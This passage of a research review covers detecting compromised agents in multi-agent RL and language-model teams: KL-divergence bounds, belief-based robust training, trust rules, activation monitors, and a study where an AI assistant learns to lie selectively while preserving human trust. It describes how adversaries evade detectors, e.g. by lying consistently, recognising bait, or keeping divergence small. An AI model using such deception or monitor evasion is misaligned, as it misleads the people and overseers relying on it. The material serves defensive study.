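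The average divergence hides the action in the same way. KL(attacked‖normal) is 4.6 nats at the decisive step, but only 0.046 nats per step when averaged over the 100 steps. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) distinguishes a limit on the average divergence from a limit that applies in every state. In its experiments, the two worked about equally well for training, where small policy changes are meant to improve the reward. They differ greatly against an adversary, because a limit on the average allows a large divergence at the most harmful step if the adversary diverges little at the others.

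A detector could flag any single action with a probability of 1% or less. But if an action with a 1% probability is available on every step, a normal agent takes at least one in 63% of 100-step episodes. If the detector applies the rule only when drones must give way, and there are two such decisions per episode, the false positive rate is at most 2% and the detector still catches this attack. It does so at the moment of the mistake, which is early enough only if the other drone has room to turn.

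### Reading the risk from the rewards

A designer can estimate where a task is vulnerable before anyone builds a detector. For each step, take the gap between the values of the best and worst actions available, assuming normal behaviour afterwards, and use the largest gap in any situation that could arise. For an episode without discounting, the lemma and Pinsker's inequality then give

loss ≤ √(½ × cumulative KL(attacked‖normal) × sum of the squared gaps)

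Because the gaps are squared, a few steps with large gaps can allow more harm than many steps with small ones. Suppose robots spend 1,000 steps on routine work where a bad action loses 0.1 points, and make one handover where a bad action loses 20. Bad actions throughout the routine work would lose 100 points, five times as many as a bad handover. But with a divergence of 0.1 nats, an adversary can take at most 0.7 points from the routine work and up to 4.5 from the handover.

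Splitting the handover into 20 separate handovers, each worth one point, would lower that second limit from 4.5 points to 1, provided that a failure in one does not spoil the others. Making the agent's normal behaviour at the handover more predictable would also help, as it does when a supervisor is deceived.

A value network trained on a well-functioning team may estimate the largest gaps poorly, because its training data contains few disastrous actions. A designer could test the suspected steps directly by forcing a bad action in simulation and measuring the loss.

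Rewards also don't show what the teammates can see. If an agent that normally moves towards an enemy 90% of the time instead moves away 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76 nats per step for a teammate that can see the enemy, but zero for one that has no information about where the enemy is, however much reward the team loses.

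## What can the team do once it suspects a member?

A team that suspects one of its members can exclude it, give less weight to its messages, or change how the others behave. Each response hurts the team's performance if the suspect isn't compromised, so the choice depends on how likely it is that the suspicion is right.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an adversary attacks 1 episode in 100. A detector catches 95% of the attacked episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones. Over 10,000 episodes, this gives:

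| | Attacked | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, come from attacked episodes. The odds of an attack are 1 to 99 before an alarm. An alarm is 19 times as likely in an attacked episode as in a normal one, so it raises the odds to 19 to 99, which is the same 16% probability.

A team that excluded every flagged agent would exclude about five healthy agents for each compromised one. This policy is worthwhile only if keeping a compromised agent does more than 5.2 times as much harm as excluding a healthy one. For most alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.96%.

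The team could instead wait for a second alarm. If the two alarms were independent, the odds would rise to 361 to 99, a probability of 78%. However, two teammates that see the same odd but harmless action will often both raise the alarm, so the second alarm usually raises the odds by less.

### Excluding or overriding the suspect

In *BARD-MARL*'s network of traffic lights, each light's controller weights the information it receives from its neighbours. After an alarm, the system sets all weights to and from the flagged lights to zero, which requires no retraining. *BARD-MARL* evaluates detection separately from the effect of cutting these links, because finding the right lights does not guarantee that traffic improves. Cutting the links stops a flagged light from misinforming its neighbours, but the light still controls its own junction and can, for example, stay green for an empty road.

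Detection was also uneven. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.843 on a grid of 25 lights, 10% of them compromised, when the adversary inverted the queue readings. Its AUC was 0.982 on a grid of 100 lights when compromised lights always showed the same phase.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) argues against isolating agents because isolation disrupts collaboration. Its method, AcMAS, looks for unusual activity inside the agent's neural network and returns the network to a harmless state, so the agent keeps its role. The team needs access to the agent's internals to do this, and the repair would not help against an adversary that replaces the actions after the network has chosen them.

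The team can also override the suspect's actions. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an adversary plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Its single-agent version first records how probable the policy makes each action in clean runs. It then scores each new step by how far the action probabilities are from their usual averages, and flags scores above the 95th percentile of the clean runs. After L flagged steps in a row, each of the agent's actions has a set probability of being replaced by the most typical action for that time step in clean runs.

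By design, about 5% of clean steps exceed the threshold. If steps exceeded it independently, three in a row would do so only about once in 8,000 steps, but unusual situations tend to last for several steps, so the real rate is probably higher. Waiting for L flagged steps also gives the adversary time to make an irreversible move. The replacement action depends on the time step, not the situation, which is a serious drawback in a team because the right action depends on where the other members are. Yu and colleagues adapt their detector for teams, whose members' behaviour can shift together when a backdoor becomes active.

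### Trusting messages according to actions

The team can keep the suspect but let the other members ignore its messages, as in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023). "Theory of mind" means working out what another agent believes or intends. In the paper's test, agents share information while trying to cover as much of a grid as possible, but a self-interested agent has learned to send misleading messages.

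Each agent sends its observation to its teammates. A receiver runs its own policy on this observation and checks whether the sender took the resulting action. This works because all the cooperative agents share the same policy and always take its most probable action.

Trust starts at 1. At step t, a match raises it by 3.7 × (matches so far) / t, and a mismatch lowers it by 3.7 × (mismatches so far) / t. After nine matches, a first mismatch lowers trust by 0.37. If half of the sender's actions have matched, each new one changes trust by about 1.85, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1, so trust depends almost entirely on the latest action.

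The team covered about as much of the grid with this rule as with a learned filter that rejected unfamiliar messages. The rule wrongly flagged healthy agents more often than it missed the self-interested one, although there were also more healthy agents to misjudge. The team did about as well when the self-interested agent sent correct messages as when it sent none, so most of the harm came from its false messages. Ignoring messages would help much less against an agent that does harm through its actions.

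An adversary could also defeat the check by lying consistently. If it wants to move left, it can report an observation that would make moving left correct. A receiver would notice the lie only if it could see part of the sender's situation itself. Piazza and Behzadan assume that a third party can verify each agent's location, which rules out some of these lies.

### Acting on a belief

Each agent can keep an estimate of the probability that a teammate is compromised and choose its actions accordingly, so the team does not have to decide whether a suspect is guilty.

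In the three-action example, each C triples the odds of an attack and each A multiplies them by 5/7. If the odds start at 1 to 99, three Cs and an A raise the probability to 16%, the same as after the alarm above. Suppose a forager with this belief can either collect an item worth 1 point alone or go to an item worth 4 points that needs the suspect's help. If a compromised partner never helps, the joint item is worth 0.84 × 4, or about 3.4 points on average, so the forager should still cooperate. It should collect the 1-point item alone only when the probability of compromise exceeds 75%.

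In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train teams to act on their beliefs about which members are compromised. They model the problem as a Bayesian game, where each player has a hidden type and the others update their beliefs about it from what they observe. Here, an agent is either cooperative or controlled by an adversary that minimises the team's reward.

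Earlier robust training produced policies that had to work on average over every possibility for which members were compromised. Li and colleagues instead train policies that take as input each agent's current belief about which members are compromised. Calculating this belief exactly would require the other agents' policies, so a recurrent network estimates it from the agent's own history. The network learns from simulated episodes in which the compromised members are known. The team and the adversary train together, and the adversary learns faster so that the team always faces a strong attack.

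Li and colleagues prove that, against the worst-case adversary, the belief-based policy eventually does at least as well as one without beliefs. The proof relies on the belief converging to the truth as time goes to infinity, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an episode that ends before there is enough evidence.

Averaged over several kinds of attack and fault, the method, EIR-MAPPO, earned 5.8% more reward than the rival methods in a simple matrix game, 5.9% more in a foraging task, and 25.5% more in a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, which the team could still win without the compromised marine. In one StarCraft game, a team trained without beliefs mistook the adversary's advance for help. Two marines retreated to draw the enemy after them, which left a weaker marine exposed. The belief-based team concentrated its fire, and a healthy marine moved forward to shield the weak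 ones.

### A guarantee against partial control

Retraining against one known attack can leave a team more vulnerable to others. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues train the defender against the strongest attack on its current policy. They study adversaries with partial control, and measure the defender's exploitability as the negative of its expected reward under the strongest attack possible with a degree of control ε.

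In one version of their algorithm, the attacker finds its best attack before each small update to the defender. Another version, which needs less computation, updates both at the same time but gives the attacker much larger steps. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's average exploitability over training comes within any chosen margin δ of the minimum. The number of updates grows as a polynomial in 1/δ, the number of states and actions, 1 / (1 − γ), and a measure of how hard the environment is to explore. In the first version, the number of updates grows as 1/δ², so halving the margin takes four times as many.

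The proof applies to a single defender that sees the full state and stores a separate set of action probabilities for every state, so it does not cover several teammates that use neural networks and have private observations. In the version that needs less computation, the defender's step size must shrink as δ⁸ and the attacker's as δ⁴. Apart from constant factors, a margin of δ = 0.1 requires the defender to take steps 10,000 times smaller than the attacker's.

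The experiments also included two-player contests. In Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck, the version that found the best attack every time produced the least exploitable player. The version that needs less computation came close when the attacker learned fast enough, and in RoboSumo it gave attackers their lowest scores at 30%, 70% and 100% control.

### Preparing for adversaries of different severity

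A team that has trained only against worst-case adversaries may respond badly to a faulty agent or to an adversary with a different goal. Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), therefore prepares the team for attacks of varying severity.

Kazari and Dán measure an attack's severity by the value it leaves a reference team, which trained without adversaries and does not adapt. They divide the severity scale into K equal groups, usually four. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, they set the reference team's value at 15.3 normally and 4 under the worst attack. Attacks that leave it with more than about 12.5 are in the mildest group, and those that leave it with less than about 6.8 are in the most severe. Proposition 3.2, once corrected, guarantees only a small divergence between these groups.

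Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a severity group and an agent to compromise, or choose no attack.
2. Train the adversary to do as much harm as possible to the current team, while its harm to the reference team stays within the chosen group.
3. Train a recurrent network to estimate from an agent's own history which teammate is compromised, if any, and how severe the attack is.
4. Train the team's policy, which receives this belief as an input.

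The second step needs two sets of simulated episodes, because the adversary's goal depends on one team and its limit on another. If l and h are the lowest and highest values that the group allows for the reference team, the adversary minimises

V_current − λ × ln(V_reference − l) − λ × ln(h − V_reference)

The two logarithms make the penalty grow without limit as the adversary approaches either boundary. If it leaves the group, the harm to the current team doesn't count in training until the adversary returns. Without these boundaries, every adversary might learn the same attack.

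Kazari and Dán prove that, if the team can see the full state and knows that it faces group k, its value falls short of the best response's by at most k/K of the range between the reference team's normal and worst values. But the reference team already meets this bound, because an attack in group k by definition lowers its value by no more than that amount, and no response can achieve more than the normal value. The argument for using BATPAL therefore depends on the experiments.

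### How well BATPAL works

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL on foraging with five agents, cooperative navigation with three, and the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM. They compared it with an ordinary MAPPO team, EIR-MAPPO, and a version of Liu and colleagues' defence adapted to teams, in which an adversary was in control on half of the steps. They also compared it with RAP, which trains against a population of worst-case adversaries, and with an "oracle" team that knew which attack it faced and had trained against it.

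The table gives results for two attacks that none of the defences was trained against. The first minimises the team's reward. The second also tries to keep the compromised agent's behaviour close to normal. The StarCraft figures are win rates, and the others are rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

| Task (openly harmful / cautious attack) | Ordinary team | EIR-MAPPO | Liu and colleagues, adapted | RAP | BATPAL | Oracle |
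|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.53 |
| Navigation | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0 / 0.05 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 0 / 0.38 | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| StarCraft MMM | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.96 |

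BATPAL did better than the other defences in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the cautious attack on 2s3z, against which RAP won 74% of games and BATPAL 71%. Without an attack, BATPAL scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all four tasks, so its robustness barely reduced its performance in normal play. EIR-MAPPO scored only 0.59 in foraging without an attack. Li and colleagues had found no such drop in its performance, but they tested it on a different foraging task.

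The scaling makes the foraging differences look larger than they are. A score of 0 corresponds to a reward of 0.40, and a score of 1 to a reward of 0.74. Under the openly harmful attack, BATPAL earned a reward of about 0.52 and the ordinary team about 0.48.

BATPAL's advantage was also less consistent than Kazari and Dán suggest. In their figures, it beat the other robust teams in 7 of 12 comparisons on the attacks those teams had trained against, although they write that it almost always did. The difference was 0.03 or less in four of the 12. On 2s3z, the adapted version of Liu and colleagues' defence won 84% of games against the mildest BATPAL adversary, while BATPAL won 66%.

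On 2s3z, full BATPAL won 72% of games against the openly harmful attack, while a version without the belief won only 33%. A version trained with the adversary's true group instead of an estimate won 34%. A team that always receives the correct label may learn to rely on it too much, and an unfamiliar attack may not behave like the training adversary in its group. Using three groups instead of four reduced the win rate against the same attack to 16%.

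Kazari and Dán treated all types as equally likely in training, so with four severity groups, at most one training episode in five was normal. With that starting assumption, evidence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 would lead to a belief of about 99% that an attack is under way. In a team that faces one attack per 100 episodes, the same evidence would support a belief of only 16%. The good results in episodes without an attack suggest that this assumption did little harm in these tasks, but a real team would still have to correct the belief for the true attack rate before using it to exclude anyone.

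EIR-MAPPO and the main version of BATPAL both assume one compromised agent whose type stays the same throughout an episode. An adversary could exploit this by acting normally until its teammates trust it.

Kazari and Dán also tested a version that treats a group of compromised agents as one large agent. On MMM, it won 32% of games against the openly harmful attack with two compromised agents and none with three. The training has to cover every possible group, and the number of groups grows quickly. A team of ten has 120 possible groups of three.

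### When a robust team's predictions go stale

Robust training can limit the harm from attacks that teammates fail to detect. On 2s3z, the cautious attack lowered the ordinary team's win rate from 96% to 38%, and BATPAL's from 98% to 71%.

But like any policy update, robust training can make the teammates' predictors outdated. A BATPAL agent acts differently once it suspects a teammate, and a predictor trained on the ordinary team has no data on this response. Suppose agent A wrongly suspects B and keeps its distance. Agent C predicted that A would stay with B, so it now suspects A. One false alarm can lead to others without any adversary. New predictors could learn these responses from simulated attacks, but detection would then depend on how closely the simulated attacks matched real ones.

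Robust behaviour may also be harder to predict. Li and colleagues show that the best robust policy may have to act partly at random, because an adversary can exploit fixed choices. Suppose robust training changes an agent's normal probabilities for A, B and C from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Even if the team updates its predictions to match, KL(actual‖predicted) for an adversary that plays (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) falls from 0.161 to 0.041 nats per step. An ideal detector with a 1% false alarm level would then need about 114 steps instead of 29.

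A limited search found no study that measures how well an action detector works on a team that has adapted in this way. Kazari and Dán report rewards and win rates for BATPAL but run no detector on it. The closest evidence comes from Piazza and Behzadan, who trained their cooperative agents for another 6 million steps alongside the self-interested agent. This changed the healthy agents' messages, and the old message filter became ineffective because it rejected too many of those messages. The trust rule worked as well as before because each agent used its own current policy to predict the others.

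BATPAL's agents also share one policy network, so they could try a similar check. An agent would have to guess both what its teammate had observed and whom that teammate suspected, and a mistake in either could make a healthy teammate look compromised.

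## Do the results hold for people and language models?

People and language models have expectations of their teammates, but they rarely assign a probability to every possible action. The actions are also often sentences or pieces of advice, which are harder to list and compare than moves in a game. A compromised adviser can still harm a team of people, and software can often pick out compromised members of language-model teams. However, unlike the experiments with simulated teams, the experiments described here do not measure how much harm an attacker must give up to avoid detection.

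### An adviser that lies selectively

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 university students in 25 trivia teams, each with three students and an AI assistant. Each team played 25 rounds. This was a more realistic test of people than the ten-person study of illusory attacks, in which the students only watched short videos.

In each round, the players chose a difficulty level, answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it in a chat. Each player then divided influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly. If a player gave 40 of 100 points to the assistant and 20 to each of the three players, and only the assistant and one player were right, those 100 points added 60 to the team's score. The players then learned the correct answer.

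For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. From round 11, without the players' knowledge, it became an adversary and planned when to give wrong answers. A wrong answer can lose the team points immediately, but it also lowers trust in the assistant, so later wrong answers do less damage. The adversary therefore needed a model of how trust changes.

One version used a formula from psychology. After s correct and f wrong answers, a player's expected trust in a teammate is

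trust = (1 + w₁ × s) / (2 + w₁ × s + w₂ × f)

where w₁ and w₂ set how strongly the player reacts to successes and failures. With both weights at 1, eight correct answers and two wrong ones give a trust of 0.75, and a third wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. The model then scales each player's trust in the four team members so that it adds up to 1. The other version was a small neural network that predicted how the players would divide their points, mainly from everyone's performance over the last five rounds.

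The adversary also chose lies that would look reasonable. It sided with the player who had been most accurate so far when that player was wrong. When all three people were right, it gave the right answer too.

The 13 teams that faced the neural-network version scored significantly less than in their first ten rounds (p < 0.01). Scores also fell for the 12 teams that faced the psychological version, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues show the losses in charts but give no percentages in the text. No team kept a helpful assistant for all 25 rounds, so fatigue or other changes during the game may have contributed. The mix of easy and hard questions stayed about the same.

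Under the neural-network attack, the players placed significantly fewer points on the assistant's chosen answer over time. But they did not learn to rely more on their best player, and Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent serious harm.

Players gave the assistant fewer points on easy questions, where they could judge the answer for themselves. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, also found that attacks reduced people's trust most on tasks where they were confident of their own judgement. Similarly, in the simulated teams, a teammate that can see the situation makes sharper predictions and notices more. An adversary that wanted to keep people's trust would probably do better to lie about hard questions.

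### Language models in the same game

Musaffar and colleagues also gave the recorded games to four language models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model saw the players' answers, their chat and who had been right in earlier rounds, but not the trivia question. It then divided 100 points among the team members. The prompt warned that one or more members might be malicious.

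All four models scored significantly less during the attack. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly more than the human teams, and the other three models scored slightly less. The two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most points, partly because they scored highest without an attack.

The experiment with language models tested whether a model could judge a human team's members from a record. Although the paper's subtitle refers to "teams of LLMs", the models did not talk to one another or choose any answers, and the adversary did not react to them.

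A lower score also doesn't prove that the adversary deceived the judge, whether a person or a model, because the team has lost a helpful assistant as well as gained an adversary. Suppose each player is right 40% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then wrong in 22% of rounds. A helpful assistant would be right in three quarters of those rounds, but the adversary gives a wrong answer, so no division of the points can score. Even a judge who always knew whom to trust would therefore lose about 17% of the points.

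### Can a language model detect the adviser?

*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested language models as detectors on the records of the same 25 teams. The detector had to label the assistant's behaviour as helpful or malicious. It read the chat, everyone's answers and the division of influence points, but not the trivia question or the wording of the possible answers.

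In the tests on five or ten rounds, half the samples came from the helpful phase and half from the adversarial phase, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Rounds seen | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% accuracy |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% accuracy |
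| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, not asked to reason | 50.0% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% accuracy |
| 1 | all models without fine-tuning | 0% detection rate, 0% false positives |
| 1 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 100% detection rate, 17.8% false positives |

Fine-tuning means further training on examples, in this case 50 labelled samples. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

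The accuracies are less precise than the paper's confidence intervals suggest. For GPT-4.1 over ten rounds, the reported 95% interval is 79.8% to 82.6%, but the test had only 50 samples, so accuracy on new teams is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way. Every helpful sample also came from the first ten rounds and every malicious one from later rounds, so some of the accuracy could come from other things that change as a game goes on, such as how the players chat.

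A larger doubt is whether the detector could see the correct answers. The paper says in one place that they were part of the detector's input and in another that they were withheld, while the prompt in its appendix lists the correct option. If the detector could see them, a very simple rule would have been a strong baseline.

The adversary attacked in 260 of its 375 rounds, or 69%. If every attack was a wrong answer and the assistant was right in the other adversarial rounds, a rule that flags every wrong answer would catch every attack. It would also flag the helpful assistant's mistakes, which make up about 17% of all rounds without an attack. The fine-tuned detector performed almost exactly this well on single rounds, so it may have learned little more than to check whether the assistant was wrong.

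A rule that flags any sample with five or more wrong answers in ten rounds would catch about 95% of malicious samples and wrongly flag 8% of helpful ones. Its accuracy would be about 93%, well above that of any language model in the table. The paper reports that simple heuristics do not easily identify the malicious behaviour, but gives no results for them.

The same rates allow a rough calculation of KL divergence. If teammates expect the assistant to be wrong 25% of the time and it is wrong 69% of the time, KL(actual‖predicted) is 0.43 nats per round. An ideal detector with a 1% false alarm level would need about 11 rounds, most of the 15-round attack. The calculation treats the rounds as independent, although the adversary chose when to lie and lied more towards the end.

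The models without fine-tuning failed on single rounds, which Musaffar, Singh and Bullo regard as a bias towards assuming good behaviour. Caution could also explain the failure. At these rates, one wrong answer multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.8, which is too little to justify an alarm if attacks are rare.

A game can be monitored as it happens by counting the rounds that the fine-tuned detector flags. Accuracy peaked at about 78%, with a threshold of three flagged rounds. If an alarm follows the third flagged round and false positives are independent, a helpful assistant would trigger a false alarm in about 26% of ten-round games and 85% of 25-round games.

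The adversary took the players' trust into account when planning its attacks, but not the detector. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo acknowledge that an attacker that optimised against the detector might evade it. Their results therefore correspond to the simulated-team tests in which the attacker ignored the detector, rather than those in which it took the detector into account.

### Why KL divergence is harder to use with language

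In principle, a language model is a policy like any other. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a language-model agent as a function from its goal, tools and past interactions to its next action. KL divergence limits how well any detector can work on observations of any kind, including sentences. But for language models, the divergence is hard to calculate and interpret.

If a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from 100,000 options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. That is far too many to list, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the random error by calculating the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each step of a sampled text. This requires the probabilities from both models. A teammate that reads a single message has neither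 set, unless it can run a copy of the healthy agent with the same instructions and history.

Different wordings can also have the same meaning. For example, an update could change a scout's preferred phrasing, while an adversary could make the scout give the wrong direction more often.

| Message | Normal | After the update | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go left" | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| "Take the left corridor" | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
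| "Go right" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| KL(actual‖normal), by wording | 0 | 1.70 nats | 0.12 nats |
| KL(actual‖normal), by meaning | 0 | 0 | 0.12 nats |

The harmless update diverges 14 times as much as the attack when divergence is measured by wording. Grouping messages by meaning solves the problem here, but someone has to decide which messages belong together. In a real conversation, a small difference in wording, such as an omitted "not", may matter a great deal.

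The third difficulty is that there may be no stable record of normal behaviour. The simulated detectors learned from thousands of episodes of the same task with fixed policies, but a language-model agent may get a new task, role or set of instructions each time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that detecting gradual changes requires a baseline of behaviour kept from one session to the next, which current systems for running agents do not provide. Even a baseline would not reveal a dormant backdoor, since the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears.

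### Detecting a compromised member of a language-model team

Detectors for language-model teams often turn messages or internal activity into vectors, lists of numbers that can be compared by distance, instead of predicting an agent's next message. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's message into a vector, then combines it with the average vectors of the agent's neighbours and of the whole team. It trains on normal conversations, using randomly distorted vectors in place of real attacks. In use, it treats the agents least similar to the others as the most suspicious.

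With GPT-4o-mini as the agents' model, *BlindGuard*'s AUC was between about 0.60 and 0.94, depending on the attack and on which agents could communicate with each other. Another detector, trained on labelled attacks, scored above 0.93 on the kinds of attack in its training data. When Miao and colleagues trained it on corrupted instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while *BlindGuard* scored between 0.73 and 0.79. These results support using normal behaviour as the reference when the attack is unknown.

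The method limits how far the results apply to a real team. The detector always flags three agents, which was the number compromised in every experiment. It also treats disagreement as suspicious, so it could flag an honest agent that is right when the others are wrong, or miss an adversary that has persuaded most of the team.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also measures distance from the current conversation instead of a fixed record. Its method averages the vectors of the team's sentences and tokens to represent the theme of the discussion, and flags agents that depart from it. The method does not need one definition of normal behaviour for all tasks, but an adversary can stay on topic and still give false information.

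AcMAS, the method from *When Agents Go Rogue*, detects suspect agents and then repairs them. It records the activity in the final layer of an agent's network as the last token of a response is produced, and flags the agent if this activity is too far from an average over normal responses. About 50 normal runs are enough for a good average. The table compares three detectors across five test sets, with attacks on instructions, tools or memory. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the false positive rate. Agents in synchronous teams work in rounds, while each agent in an asynchronous team acts when its task is ready.

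| Detector | Synchronous teams | Asynchronous teams |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95; 4–6% | 0.92–0.94; 5–7% |
| Detector trained on labelled attacks | 0.69–0.74; 20–26% | 0.41–0.46; 45–50% |
| *BlindGuard* | 0.54–0.58; 30–35% | 0.31–0.35; 52–56% |

Even at these low false positive rates, AcMAS would often raise false alarms in a team that checks many agents repeatedly. Its good results may also partly reflect how the attacks worked. The final-layer activity summarises everything the agent has read, so AcMAS may be detecting corrupted text in the agent's input rather than a decision to behave harmfully. Testing it on healthy agents given unusual but harmless instructions would help to distinguish these two possibilities. AcMAS also becomes less accurate on a new kind of task until it has normal examples from that task. *When Agents Go Rogue* leaves to future work the problem of attackers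 that gradually shift their activity.

A team can also create situations in which it knows what to expect. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) studies agents that hide their intentions while keeping to their roles, and combines monitoring with increasingly probing questionnaires. *DASH* (2025) uses "bait tasks" to expose compromised members of a team of people and machines, and reports mission success of about 80% under high attack rates. If a healthy member would almost always respond to the bait the same way, a single different response is strong evidence of a compromise. However, an adversary that recognises the bait can respond correctly and then resume the attack.
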